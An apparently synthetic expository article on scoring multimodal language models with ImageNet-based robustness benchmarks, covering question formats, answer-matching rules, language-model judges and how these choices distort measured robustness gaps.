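# Testing multimodal language models on image robustness benchmarks built for classifiers

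## Fixed-label robustness tests and what changes when the model answers in words

An image robustness benchmark is a set of labelled pictures used to measure how much accuracy an image classifier loses when the pictures change in some systematic way but the classes stay the same. Most well-known ones are based on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers have used to train and compare classifiers since about 2010. ImageNet-A contains photographs that an older classifier got wrong, ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, tattoos and the like, and ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects at odd angles. Their designers built them for classifiers that pick one label from a fixed list.

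A multimodal language model (also abbreviated MLLM, LMM, LVLM or VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. It may describe a photograph as "a fluffy dog", which is correct but isn't one of ImageNet's labels. To run such a model on a robustness benchmark, evaluators have to turn each image into a question and each answer into a label. Published evaluations do this in quite different ways, and the choice of method sometimes affects the score more than the changes to the images do.

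### One label from a closed list

The relevant version of ImageNet comes from a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers' 2014 account, reports 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images, and most papers test on the validation images. Each image has exactly one correct label. The classes come from WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy. The organisers chose classes so that none is an ancestor of another, which is why there are classes for 120 dog breeds but no class for "dog".

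Given a photograph of a Keeshond, a Dutch breed of spitz, a conventional classifier produces 1,000 scores, one for each class on a fixed list, and the class with the highest score is its answer. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which that class matches the label. Synonyms make no difference because the output is a position on the list, and the list settles how specific the answer must be. Synonyms and specificity both cause trouble when a model answers in words.

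One label per image is a simplification. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, checked whether each candidate picture contained a given class. Their instructions encouraged them to accept pictures regardless of clutter or the number of objects, so a photograph labelled Keeshond may also show a sofa. A classifier can learn from the training images which object usually gets the label, but a model that answers in free text may reply "a sofa", which is also true.

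### Five shift sets

A shift set keeps the classes of an original benchmark, or some of them, and replaces the images.

ImageNetV2 stays closest to the original ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated ImageNet's collection procedure as exactly as they could, using Flickr uploads from a similar period and the same task layout for the Mechanical Turk workers. Accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. They built three versions from one pool of candidate images, differing only in how often workers had picked an image as belonging to its class. Classifiers lost 11.8 points on average on the version closest to ImageNet's own selection rates, and 3.2 on the version where at least 70% of workers had picked each image. They gained 2.1 points on the version with the most-picked images. Changing only the selection rule can therefore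 shift accuracy by about 14 points, even when the answer format stays the same.

To build ImageNet-A, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded images from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and removed those that two versions of ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, could classify. This reduced 81,413 dragonfly pictures to 8,925. A cap on repeated confusions reduced them to 1,452, and the team picked 80 of those by hand. Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes. On ImageNet-A, a DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, got about 2%, while the team estimates human accuracy at roughly 90%.

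ImageNet-R collects the kinds of images that ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out, such as paintings and drawings. For *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) searched mainly Flickr for cartoons, origami, embroidery, sculptures and video-game images of ImageNet objects. Crowdworkers and then graduate students removed incorrect images.

ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each cover only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Both teams chose classes so that every error would be glaring, unlike mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. ImageNet-A also drops classes that overlap, such as "honeycomb" and "bee", while ImageNet-R favours things people like to draw, such as strawberries rather than radiators. Both sets therefore lack many of the fine distinctions that make ImageNet awkward to answer in words.

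ImageNet-Sketch keeps all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so a model does have to tell a sketched Keeshond from a sketched Samoyed. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019) collected the images through black-and-white Google image searches for "sketch of" plus the class name, with irrelevant results deleted by hand. Classes left with fewer than 50 images were topped up with flipped and rotated copies.

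For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had crowdworkers photograph objects in their own homes, following random instructions about rotation, background and camera angle. Of its 313 classes, 113 also occur in ImageNet, and on those, classifiers of the time lost 40 to 45 points of accuracy. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) counts 18,574 images in the shared classes, so well over half of ObjectNet's images belong to classes that ImageNet lacks.

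| Shift set | Images | Classes | What the images are | ImageNet classes to compare with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | new photographs, original procedure | all 1,000 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong | the same 200 |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | art, toys and other renditions | the same 200 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | black-and-white sketches | all 1,000 |
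| ObjectNet | 50,000 | 313 | objects posed at home | the 113 shared |

### The robustness gap and effective robustness

The robustness gap is accuracy on the original test set minus accuracy on the shift set. The last column of the table matters because both accuracies must cover the same classes. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet images from the 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions, a gap of 56 points. The network's accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes is about 76%, so using that figure as the baseline would shrink the gap to about 40 points.

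Even a correctly computed gap leaves a difficulty, which Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate with two models. One drops from 80% to 75%, the other from 90% to 76%. The second is better on the shift set and yet loses almost three times as much. Since more accurate models generally do better on shifted images too, Taori and colleagues ask how far a model exceeds what its original accuracy predicts. They call this effective robustness:

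ρ(f) = acc_shift(f) − β(acc_orig(f))

The baseline β is a curve fitted to 78 classifiers that had ordinary ImageNet training and no special robustness technique. The fit uses a logit scale, which stretches accuracies near 0% and 100%. For ImageNetV2, a straight line without the logit scale also fits well, and Recht and colleagues give it as 1.11 × acc_orig − 20.2. A classifier with 80% accuracy on ImageNet should therefore get 68.6% on ImageNetV2. If it gets 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points.

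A high ρ does not guarantee a useful model, because a technique can raise ρ while lowering accuracy on both the standard and shifted test sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted-set accuracy that a technique produces. ImageNet-A needs a further adjustment. Models weaker than the ResNet-50 used to filter its images score near chance, and accuracy rises steeply among stronger models, so the baseline bends sharply and needs two separate fits.

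More training images do not by themselves lift a model above the line. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) notes that changing the size of a training set but not its composition changes accuracy without changing effective robustness. The models that were well above the line were contrastive classifiers.

### From picture to class name by two routes

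A contrastive classifier labels an image by finding the class name whose text embedding lies closest to the image embedding, an embedding being a list of numbers that a network computes for its input. CLIP, from OpenAI, is the standard example, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes how it works. Training teaches an image encoder and a text encoder to give matching images and captions similar embeddings. To classify the Keeshond, the tester puts every class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and encodes the 1,000 sentences. The predicted class is

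ŷ = argmax over c of cos(image embedding, text embedding of c)

where cos, the cosine similarity, is largest when two embeddings point the same way. The method is "zero-shot": it involves no training on ImageNet's labelled images.

The wording of the prompt already affects accuracy at this stage. "Crane" names two ImageNet classes, a bird and a machine, so the word alone is ambiguous. The template adds 1.3 points on ImageNet over bare class names, and averaging over 80 templates adds another 3.5. The best CLIP model reaches 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, and the CLIP models close up to 75% of the accuracy gap between ImageNet and the natural shift sets. On ObjectNet, accuracy rose by 2.3 points when the testers used its own class names instead of ImageNet's. But the prediction is always one of the names on the list, and the tester can shorten that list to four names or 26.

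A multimodal language model generates a reply instead of comparing the picture with a list of 1,000 class names. *African or European Swallow?* (Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš, 2024) describes the usual design. An image encoder, often CLIP's, computes features of the picture, a small network converts them into the form in which the language model receives words, and the language model generates the reply. A tester could make the model score every class name as a possible reply, as PaLI's developers did on ImageNet, but this takes a lot of computation when the list is long. Asking a question and reading the answer takes less.

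### What a conversion has to settle

Geigle and colleagues show two open models a picture of a Keeshond and ask for the breed. Idefics-2 answers correctly, but LLaVA 1.5 answers "Samoyed", another spitz breed. How a benchmark scores either model on this picture depends on four decisions that are implicit in a fixed-label test.

An open-ended question shows the model no candidate names. A multiple-choice question shows the correct name among wrong ones, called distractors, and its difficulty depends on how many there are and how they were chosen. Suppose the image shows a Keeshond and the tester draws three distractors at random from the other 999 ImageNet classes. Only 119 of those classes are dogs, so in about 68% of such questions the Keeshond is the only dog listed, and a model can answer correctly just by recognizing that the image shows a dog. *Revisiting MLLMs* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues,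 2024) uses 25 random distractors, of which about three will be dogs on average. Geigle and colleagues instead use the three wrong names that a CLIP model ranks closest to the image, which makes "Samoyed" a likely option. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) includes a format that lists all 1,000 class names, and therefore every dog breed in ImageNet.

**Answer matching** is how the tester interprets the model's reply. Geigle and colleagues ask for a letter and count the reply as correct if it begins with the right one. "Keeshond" without a letter is marked wrong, and the rule, taken literally, would treat "A Keeshond" as choosing option A. For full-list questions, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* requires an exact match after lowercasing, so "Wolfspitz", another name for the breed, counts as an out-of-list answer and is marked wrong. For open-ended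 questions, the same evaluation embeds the reply and takes the nearest class name, so every reply gets a label, even one as general as "dog".

"Dog", "spitz" and "Keeshond" are all correct answers for a photo of a Keeshond. A list of candidate names shows the model how specific its answer should be. Without one, the tester has to indicate this another way, such as by putting a few sample answers in the prompt, or decide how much credit "dog" deserves. Geigle and colleagues consider open-ended classification ill-posed for this reason, although they concede that people outside a laboratory are more likely to ask open-ended questions.

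On ImageNet, Liu and colleagues measure 96.3% accuracy for a CLIP model that chooses among 26 class names. CLIP's best published accuracy with all 1,000 names is 76.2%. A multimodal model that scores 90% on 26-option questions is above the second figure but below the first, and only the first is a fair comparison because it also uses 26 options.

All this applies to the original test set as much as to the shift set, so the format acts on both halves of the robustness gap, and the effects need not cancel. A crude model of guessing makes the point. Suppose a model recognises a share k of the images and guesses evenly among n options on the rest. Its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/n, and the gap between two test sets becomes

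gap = (k_orig − k_shift) × (1 − 1/n)

If a model recognises 90% of the original set and 50% of the shift set, the true gap is 40 points. If it guesses at random on the rest, the measured gap would be 38.5 points with 26 options, 30 with four and 20 with two. Models can often rule out some distractors, which tends to shrink the gap further. Open-ended questions can instead exaggerate the gap. If a model answers "Keeshond" to the photograph and "a drawing of a dog" to the sketch, a strict matching rule records a failure on the sketch, even if the model would have picked the right breed from a list both times.

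Four-option questions also distort effective robustness, because its baseline comes from classifiers that choose among all the classes. A model that scores 80% on ImageNet and 68.6% on ImageNetV2 is exactly on the baseline. Under the same guessing assumption, four-option questions raise its scores to 85% and 76.5%. The baseline predicts only 74.2% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 85% on ImageNet, so the model appears to have more than two points of effective robustness, which come entirely from the question format. A usable baseline for four-option scores would have to come from classifiers choosing among the same four options.

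## Open-ended answers and the rules that match them to labels

An open-ended question offers no options to guess from, so the model's score depends on the rule evaluators use to decide whether a reply such as "a fluffy dog" matches the label "Keeshond". Depending on that rule, the accuracy of the same replies can range from 2% to 41%.

### Early scores on ImageNet

Those two figures come from *GIT* (2022), which introduced a captioning model of the same name. Before the model was trained on ImageNet's labels, its captions equalled the class name for 1.93% of images and contained it for 40.88%. Restricting the output to ImageNet's class names gave an accuracy of 33.48%. The paper suggests that a captioning model is less suited to naming a category outright than to describing a picture. After fine-tuning on five labelled images per class, the three figures were 79.79%, 80.15% and 80.95%, so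 the choice of rule made little difference once the model had learned ImageNet's names.

Evaluators of multimodal language models adopted the more lenient rule, that a reply is correct if it contains the class name. In *LVLM-eHub*, Xu, Shao and colleagues (2023) gave eight models the prompt "The photo of the" and checked whether the continuation contained the name. On ImageNet, scores ranged from 19.29% for Otter to 26.68% for mPLUG-Owl, while the best supervised classifier at the time reached 91.10%. With the same prompt and rule, the eight models scored between 58% and 68% on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes have everyday names such as "cat" and "ship".

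Xu and colleagues conclude that the models' perception has much room for improvement. But some of the shortfall must come from vocabulary rather than perception, since the answer "dog" is marked wrong for all 120 of ImageNet's dog breeds. The scores can't show how much. The team ran into the same problem with captions. LLaMA-Adapter V2 scored badly on a standard measure of word overlap, but its captions were fairly accurate according to two measures of similarity in meaning.

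### Four ways to score one reply

Scoring replies with a single rule doesn't show what kind of failure each wrong answer is, so Conti and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, score every reply in four ways. They ask 13 open models with at most 8 billion parameters, "What type of object is in this image?" The images come from ten classification datasets, none of which is a distribution-shift set. The datasets cover everyday objects, places, textures, human actions, satellite images, flowers, food, pets, cars and aircraft.

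The four metrics compare a reply with the label as follows.

- Text inclusion is 1 if the label occurs in the reply as a string of characters, and 0 otherwise.
- Llama inclusion is 1 if Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model that sees the two texts but not the image, judges that they match, and 0 otherwise.
- Semantic similarity is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the whole reply and the embedding of the label. Sentence-BERT, a network that embeds sentences by meaning, computes both.
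- Concept similarity splits the reply into phrases, compares each phrase with the label in the same way and keeps the best match.

Suppose the label is "sofa" and the model replies "The object in the image is a couch." Text inclusion is 0 because the reply doesn't contain "sofa". Llama should accept the reply, since the two words are synonyms. Semantic similarity compares the whole sentence with the label, and the words around "couch" lower the score. Concept similarity is higher because it can compare just "a couch" with "sofa". A reply of only "couch" would have had a higher semantic similarity, even though the model had recognised the same object.

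Llama's ratings and concept similarity can also conflict. For a picture of a Caesar salad, Llama marks "food" as correct and "pasta salad" as wrong, although "pasta salad" is closer in meaning to the label. Conti and colleagues use such disagreements to sort replies into four groups, with a concept similarity cut-off that they call arbitrary.

| | Concept similarity above 0.6 | Concept similarity below 0.6 |
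|---|---|---|
| Llama accepts | correct and specific: "mobile phone" for a cellphone | correct but generic: "dog" for a pug |
| Llama rejects | wrong but specific: "pug" for a Pomeranian | wrong and generic: "sofa" for a Dalmatian |

### Results that depend on the metric

To compare the models with CLIP on open-ended terms, Conti and colleagues use two methods that do without a list of class names. CLIP retrieval returns whichever caption in a large database lies closest to the image. CaSED goes a step further, extracting candidate names from the retrieved captions and choosing among them. For reference, CLIP also classifies the images in the usual way, with the class list. These are averages over the ten datasets, in percent:

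| Method | Text inclusion | Llama inclusion | Semantic similarity | Concept similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 22.9 | 60.3 | 38.3 | 57.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 12.1 | 48.1 | 33.1 | 48.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 10.2 | 46.5 | 38.8 | 45.1 |
| CaSED | 14.9 | 38.2 | 50.2 | 50.9 |
| CLIP retrieval | 19.1 | 33.2 | 37.3 | 56.0 |
| CLIP with the class list | 67.9 | 67.9 | 82.0 | 82.0 |

Conti and colleagues conclude that multimodal language models generally beat the open-ended contrastive methods, but this conclusion depends heavily on using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. By Llama's verdicts, it holds for all 13 models. Only three of them score above CLIP retrieval on text inclusion, and five do on concept similarity. None comes near CaSED on semantic similarity, which they attribute to CaSED's terse output.

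When CLIP is given the class list, it beats all 13 models on average, even by Llama's lenient count. A newer model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, comes close at 66.8%, although its text inclusion is only 35.1%. On a subset of the datasets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 77.3% by Llama's count, slightly above CLIP's 75.5% but below the 84.0% of SigLIP, a later contrastive classifier. These comparisons are uneven because CLIP is given the possible names, while the language models are scored by a judge that accepts vaguer answers than CLIP could ever give. On the aircraft dataset, LLaVA-OneVision 7B scores 68.9% by Llama's count against CLIP's 27.2%, but its text inclusion is 0.0%, so the higher score doesn't show that it is better at recognising aircraft.

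Some of the errors have little to do with recognition. Conti and colleagues ran RAM++, a model that lists the things visible in an image, and compared its tags with the replies marked wrong. Between 30% and 60% of those replies, depending on the model, closely matched one of the tags. In these cases the model probably named something else in the image, such as the sofa behind a dog. Other errors are real confusions between similar things, such as a euphonium and a trombone. When Llama scored the replies, every model always failed on a few classes, including "watercress" and "Egyptian mau".

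### How often string matching is wrong

String rules mostly err by rejecting correct replies. Text inclusion rejects every synonym of the label, and it rejects "labrador" if the label is "labrador dog". It can also accept a wrong reply, because "trash can" contains the label "can". Exact matching avoids that error but also rejects the correct reply "a can", unless the evaluator strips the article first.

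The best measurements of how often such rules agree with people come from visual question answering, where questions are about an image but the answer need not name an object. *Encyclopedic VQA* (2023) had an expert mark people's answers to questions about fine-grained categories such as species. Exact matching agreed with the expert in 68% of cases, and every disagreement was a correct answer that the rule had rejected. BERT matching, which uses a trained language model to classify two answers as equivalent or not, agreed in 96%.

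The loss can be much larger when a verbose model answers. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 32% on VQAv2, a widely used question-answering dataset, under the official string-based rule and 88% after people corrected the rule's mistakes. Across the 12 models evaluated, the string-based scores had a rank correlation of 0.09 with scores from a language-model judge, whose agreement with people was 0.95. The string rule therefore put the models in an almost random order, which is worse than lowering all their scores by the same amount.

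*TinyLVLM-eHub* (2023), a reduced version of Xu and colleagues' benchmark, found a less serious problem, with word matching agreeing with human markers on 86.3% of replies from 12 models. The five datasets used have short answers from a closed set, such as yes or no, which suit word matching. None of them tests object naming, so the figure doesn't apply directly to ImageNet labels.

### Nearest class name

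Synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa" have similar embeddings, so comparing embeddings can match a reply to a label that uses a different word. The nearest-name rule in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* relies on this. It picks the class name whose embedding is closest to the reply's, just as CLIP picks the class name whose embedding is closest to the image's.

Even "dog" is matched to the nearest breed name, so it is marked correct for photographs of that breed and incorrect for the other 119. The rule can also mark a wrong answer correct. If the list has no pasta salad, a model that replies "pasta salad" to a photograph of Caesar salad may well be matched to "Caesar salad", since the two are close in meaning. An evaluator can require a minimum similarity before accepting a match, but a long sentence containing the right word may then fall below the threshold, as with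 semantic similarity above. The agreement figures for string and BERT matching are of little use for judging this rule, because deciding whether two answers are equivalent is a different task from picking the nearest of 1,000 names.

### A language model as judge

A judge can handle both synonyms and long sentences, but it tends to accept too much. On Stanford Cars, whose 196 classes are all cars labelled by make, model and year, Llama, acting as the judge, accepted 84.4% of LLaVA-OneVision 7B's replies. Text inclusion was 0.0% and average concept similarity was 35.4%, so most of the replies were probably no more specific than "car" and should have been rejected.

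A more specific question can lower the judge's score. When Conti and colleagues asked Idefics2 "What type of aircraft" instead of "What type of object" on the aircraft dataset, text inclusion rose by 2.4 points, but Llama inclusion fell by 37.3. This is probably because "airplane" is a safe reply, whereas a model that names a variant often names the wrong one. Conti and colleagues do not appear to have checked Llama's judgments against human ones.

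*TinyLVLM-eHub* did check its judge against people. It had ChatGPT mark each reply under five different prompts and combined the verdicts. Agreement with people rose from 86.3% with word matching to 88.9%, a smaller gain than one might expect. It rose for 11 of the 12 models but fell from 92.0% to 86.4% for Google's Bard. Bard tended to add text after its answer, and the developers suspect that this misled the judge.

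Scores from judging models can also be hard to repeat. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) notes that these scores correlate with human marking better than those from other automatic methods, but that they change with the wording of the prompt and with updates to the judging model. An evaluator who scores ImageNet one year and ImageNet-R the next may therefore have used different matching rules without knowing it.

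The judge can also look at the picture. In *Unconstrained Open Vocabulary Image Classification* (2024), a multimodal language model describes the image, then decides which nouns are present, checking up to 15 candidates at a time. It judges each noun up to five times. "Sofa" then counts as correct when there is a sofa behind the Keeshond, which removes the false rejects seen with RAM++. But this score measures whether an answer is true of the image, so it isn't comparable to a fixed-label classifier's score, which measures whether the classifier picked the one label the annotators chose.

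### Answering first and choosing afterwards

*You May Speak Freely* (Lawrence, Saha and colleagues, 2025) proposes nlg2choice, a method that lets the model answer freely but still produces a class name from a list, as a classifier does. The model first sees the image and an open-ended question, such as "What is the species of bird in this image?", and replies in its own words. The same model then receives its reply and the full list of class names, without the image, and chooses the class that the reply indicates.

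Constrained decoding ensures that this second answer is a class name from the list. A language model writes in fragments of words, and at each step the program blocks every fragment that can't lead to a class name. After "B", the output can still become "Baltimore Oriole" or "Belted Kingfisher", but once the model adds "altimore", only "Baltimore Oriole" is possible.

Lawrence and colleagues compared this with constrained decoding applied directly to the image. They used seven datasets of birds, flowers, aircraft, cars and food, with between 100 and 1,486 classes, and averaged the results for each dataset over 15 wordings of the question. Average accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.4% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, from 37.0% to 45.5% for Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and from 17.1% to 24.0% for InternVL3 8B. The prompts for the direct method included an instruction to answer with the name only, which helped it. Without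 that instruction, Qwen's accuracy on 200 bird species was 0.9%, presumably because the model was about to begin a sentence and the program forced it to begin a bird's name. GIT's drop from 40.88% to 33.48% under a restricted vocabulary looks like a milder case of the same problem.

To check how faithfully the second stage matches free replies to labels, annotators marked the species named in a sample of replies. When a reply clearly named a species on the list, Qwen picked that species in 97.9% of cases, InternVL3 in 93.3% and Llama in 79.0%. Some of Llama's low accuracy therefore comes from matching its own answers to the wrong labels. In one case, a model called a chipping sparrow a painted bunting, and the second stage changed that to a scarlet tanager.

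A larger difficulty is that 34.6% of the free replies gave an answer that isn't on the list, and the second stage must still choose a name from it. Sometimes this repairs a harmless mismatch, as when the reply is "Northern Mockingbird" and the list has only "Mockingbird". Lawrence and colleagues suspect that it also causes some close but wrong replies to be scored as correct. For instance, a reply of "Glaucous Gull" can be matched to "Glaucous-winged Gull", a different species. If the photograph shows a glaucous-winged gull, that match is a false accept.

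With four options per question, the two-stage method changed each model's average accuracy by less than 0.6 points compared with asking for a letter. The test used five sets of animals, plants and artefacts, two of them from ImageNet. Extracting an answer therefore seems to be a problem mainly when the list of options is long.

The matching rule can also determine whether a prompt change appears to help. Conti and colleagues found that adding "Think step by step." raised Llama inclusion on the flower dataset by 13.6 points for Qwen2-VL 7B, but lowered text inclusion by 4.9. Lawrence and colleagues measured a loss of 7.9 points on flowers with nlg2choice when they made Qwen2.5-VL begin its reply with a similar phrase. Although the models and prompts differ somewhat, an evaluator using just one of these three scores would recommend step-by-step reasoning for naming flowers only if that score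 were Llama inclusion.

### The effect on a robustness gap

Let k be the share of images that a model names correctly, r the share of its correct replies that the rule rejects, and a the share of its wrong replies that the rule accepts. The measured accuracy is

m = k(1 − r) + (1 − k)a

If r and a are the same on the original test set and the shift set, then

measured gap = (k_orig − k_shift) × (1 − r − a)

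Matching errors therefore shrink the gap even if the shift doesn't change how the model words its replies. Suppose a model names 90% of the original images correctly and 50% of the shifted ones. If r is 30% and there are no false accepts, it scores 63% and 35%, so the gap is 28 points instead of 40. With a lenient judge, where a is 30% and there are no false rejects, the scores are 93% and 65%, which are also 28 points apart. False rejects at a constant rate preserve the ratio of the two accuracies, since 35/63 equals 50/90, but false accepts do not.

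When the shift changes how the model words its replies, r, the share of correct replies that the rule rejects, also changes. Suppose the model's true accuracy is 90% on photographs and 50% on renditions, a gap of 40 points. If the rule rejects 30% of correct replies to photographs but 60% of correct replies to renditions, the scores are 63% and 20%, and the measured gap is 43 points. If it rejected 54% on the renditions, the measured gap would match the true gap by coincidence.

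Such a change is most likely with renditions. Asked what type of object is in a picture of a plush Keeshond, a model may reasonably reply "a toy", which text inclusion will reject. "A painting of a Keeshond" passes text inclusion but fails an exact match. Nearest-name matching might assign "a toy dog" to "toy poodle", which is an ImageNet class. With nlg2choice, a model that has replied only "a toy" must then choose a class without being shown the image again. A judge that is given the image would probably accept "a toy", but it would also have to recognise the rendition, so its error rate may rise along with that of the model under test.

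A literature search found no measurement of r or a on ImageNet-R or any other set of renditions. Conti and colleagues' results suggest that r can vary a lot between datasets. On Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, Qwen2-VL 7B scores 84.3% when Llama judges the replies and 63.2% under text inclusion. On SUN397, a collection of places, it scores 73.0% and 29.5%. If Llama's verdicts are correct and it accepts every reply that text inclusion accepts, text inclusion rejects about 25% of correct replies on Caltech101 and 60% on SUN397. These aren't estimates for a shift set, because the two datasets differ in classes as well as images, and Llama accepts too many replies. But the two rates are about as far apart as those in the example, where the difference widened the gap from 28 points to 43.

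Measuring r and a would take no new method. People would mark a random sample of replies from the original set and another from the shift set, much as Lawrence and colleagues' annotators did for birds, and estimate both rates separately for each set. The evaluator could then recover the share of correct answers on each:

k = (m − a) / (1 − r − a)

The correction becomes unstable when r and a add up to nearly 1, as they might for a string-matching rule on car labels that include the year.

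## How specific an answer must be: follow-up questions, taxonomies and coarse categories

Even with a perfect matching rule, evaluators must decide whether "dog" should count as correct for a Keeshond. Geigle and colleagues call the question "What is this?" ill-posed partly because the required level of detail is unclear, and recognising a Keeshond is much harder than recognising a dog. Another reason they give is that datasets list only some of the names for a class. A Keeshond is also called a "Dutch Barge Dog", for example, and adding such synonyms by hand is feasible for a few classes but not for thousands.

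Better matching can handle most synonyms, but the evaluator still has to decide how specific an answer must be, since "dog" and "Keeshond" are both correct for a photo of a Keeshond. Geigle and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the model answer options. Without options, evaluators can ask a follow-up question, give partial credit for general answers, or use classes so broad that a general answer is enough.

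The choice depends partly on why the model answered "dog". It may be unable to identify the breed, or it may be able to but leave it out because the prompt didn't ask for it. This ambiguity doesn't arise with a fixed-label classifier, which has to choose a name from its list.

### Asking a second question

Ging, Bravo and Brox (2024), in *Open-ended VQA benchmarking of Vision-Language models by exploiting Classification datasets*, give the model another chance to answer when its first answer does not match the label. Their ImageNet procedure has four steps.

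1. They crop the photograph to the largest box around the labelled object. Without the crop, "a tree with no leaves" can be a true answer to a picture whose label is "porcupine".
2. They ask a general question, such as "What's this?", and score the reply with the nearest-name rule, using the embeddings of EVA-CLIP, a contrastive classifier.
3. After a miss, they look up the ancestors of the true label in WordNet and pick the one closest to the reply. If the similarity is at least 0.37, that ancestor goes into a follow-up question. For a Newfoundland, the reply "A black dog standing in the water" leads to "What type of dog is this?"
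4. If no ancestor is close enough, they ask "What type of object is this?" They score the second reply by the same rule as the first.

The eight models tested date from 2022 and 2023. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in percent for five of them, under the nearest-name rule and under the rule that the reply must contain the class name.

| Model | Nearest name, first reply | Nearest name, after follow-up | Contains name, first reply | Contains name, after follow-up |
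|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 OPT | 57.1 | 67.2 | 35.5 | 40.3 |
| LLaVA | 45.1 | 57.1 | 23.2 | 27.6 |
| InstructBLIP Vicuna | 39.7 | 55.1 | 20.0 | 27.4 |
| BLIP, trained on question answering | 24.5 | 34.7 | 10.2 | 15.0 |
| X2-VLM Large | 23.7 | 33.5 | 9.4 | 13.7 |

Averaged over all eight models, nearest-name accuracy rose from 38.4% to 49.6%, about 11 points. Ging and colleagues describe this as a 32% improvement, which is a relative figure. For comparison, EVA-CLIP gets 81.6% on the same cropped images when it chooses from the class list.

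The follow-up question also narrowed LLaVA's lead over InstructBLIP Vicuna from 5.4 points to 2.0, so much of that lead came from how specific the models' first answers were. With the follow-up, the wording of the first question mattered less. For another version of InstructBLIP, the standard deviation across three wordings fell from 3.8 points to 0.7.

Some of the gain may come from the follow-up procedure itself. Only misses get a second question, so a correct first answer can never turn into a wrong one. The evaluator also uses the true label to write the question, so the question can give away part of the answer. If a model calls a Keeshond "a wolf", the closest ancestor might be "dog", and the follow-up would then tell the model that the animal is a dog. The similarity threshold is meant to prevent such hints, but Ging and colleagues set it by looking at examples. Asking only "What type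 of object is this?" after every miss would show how much the hints contribute.

None of their datasets is a shift set. To use the procedure on one, an evaluator would also need object bounding boxes for the shifted images. Cropping raised BLIP-2 OPT's first-reply accuracy on ImageNet by 8 points and LLaVA's by 2, so cropping only the original images would distort the robustness gap by a different amount for each model.

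### Did the model know the name?

In one of Ging and colleagues' examples, LLaVA describes a Dalmatian as "a large black and white dog" but names the breed when asked what type of dog it is. In another, X2-VLM calls a slip-on shoe a "shoe" and answers "black" when asked what type. X2-VLM probably couldn't name the type, although "black" is also a fair answer to a loosely worded question.

The follow-up question turned between 10% and 26% of the first-round misses into correct answers, depending on the model. So a vague first question alone doesn't explain most of the misses, at least for these older models.

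A newer model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, appears to have more of the knowledge that specific answers require. Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, had it name the main object in pictures of flowers, food, pets, cars and aircraft. On the cars and aircraft, almost 75% of its answers were correct but generic. When they drew 64 answers for each image and kept the best one, the answers were much more specific and more often correct, though a fair number were still too general. They conclude that the model has much of the knowledge but seldom uses it, perhaps because general words are much more common in its training data.

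That test is generous because the evaluator uses the label to pick the best of the 64 answers. The aircraft dataset has 100 classes, so a program that named one at random each time would be right at least once in 64 tries for about 47% of the images (1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47). A model that could narrow the choice to ten classes, but couldn't tell those ten apart, would succeed almost every time by guessing among them.

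Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, which makes answers similar to the rewarded ones more likely. The reward for each image depended on the best answer in a batch of attempts, so the model wasn't penalized for a general answer if it never managed a more specific one. They used only pictures of birds, but the model's answers also became more specific on the other subjects, without becoming less correct. Pictures of birds can't teach a model the names of aircraft, so it must have known at least some of those names already.

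Telling the model to be specific worked less well, because it gave more specific answers but also more wrong ones. Conti and colleagues had seen something similar when they asked about the type of aircraft instead of the type of object. For some images, then, the model couldn't correctly give a more specific answer than "airplane".

*Finer* (Kim and Ji, 2024) removed the ambiguity about how specific an answer must be by asking about the same images at three levels. Each narrower question named the category one level up. On iNaturalist, a collection of animal and plant photographs, GPT-4V scored 100% at the level of "bird", 83.1% at the level of "parrot" and 18.8% at the level of species. LLaVA-1.5 13B scored 96.9%, 40.6% and 1.6%. Both models mostly failed to give the species name even when asked for it. The label had to appear word for word near the start of the reply, but synonyms are unlikely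 to explain a drop of this size.

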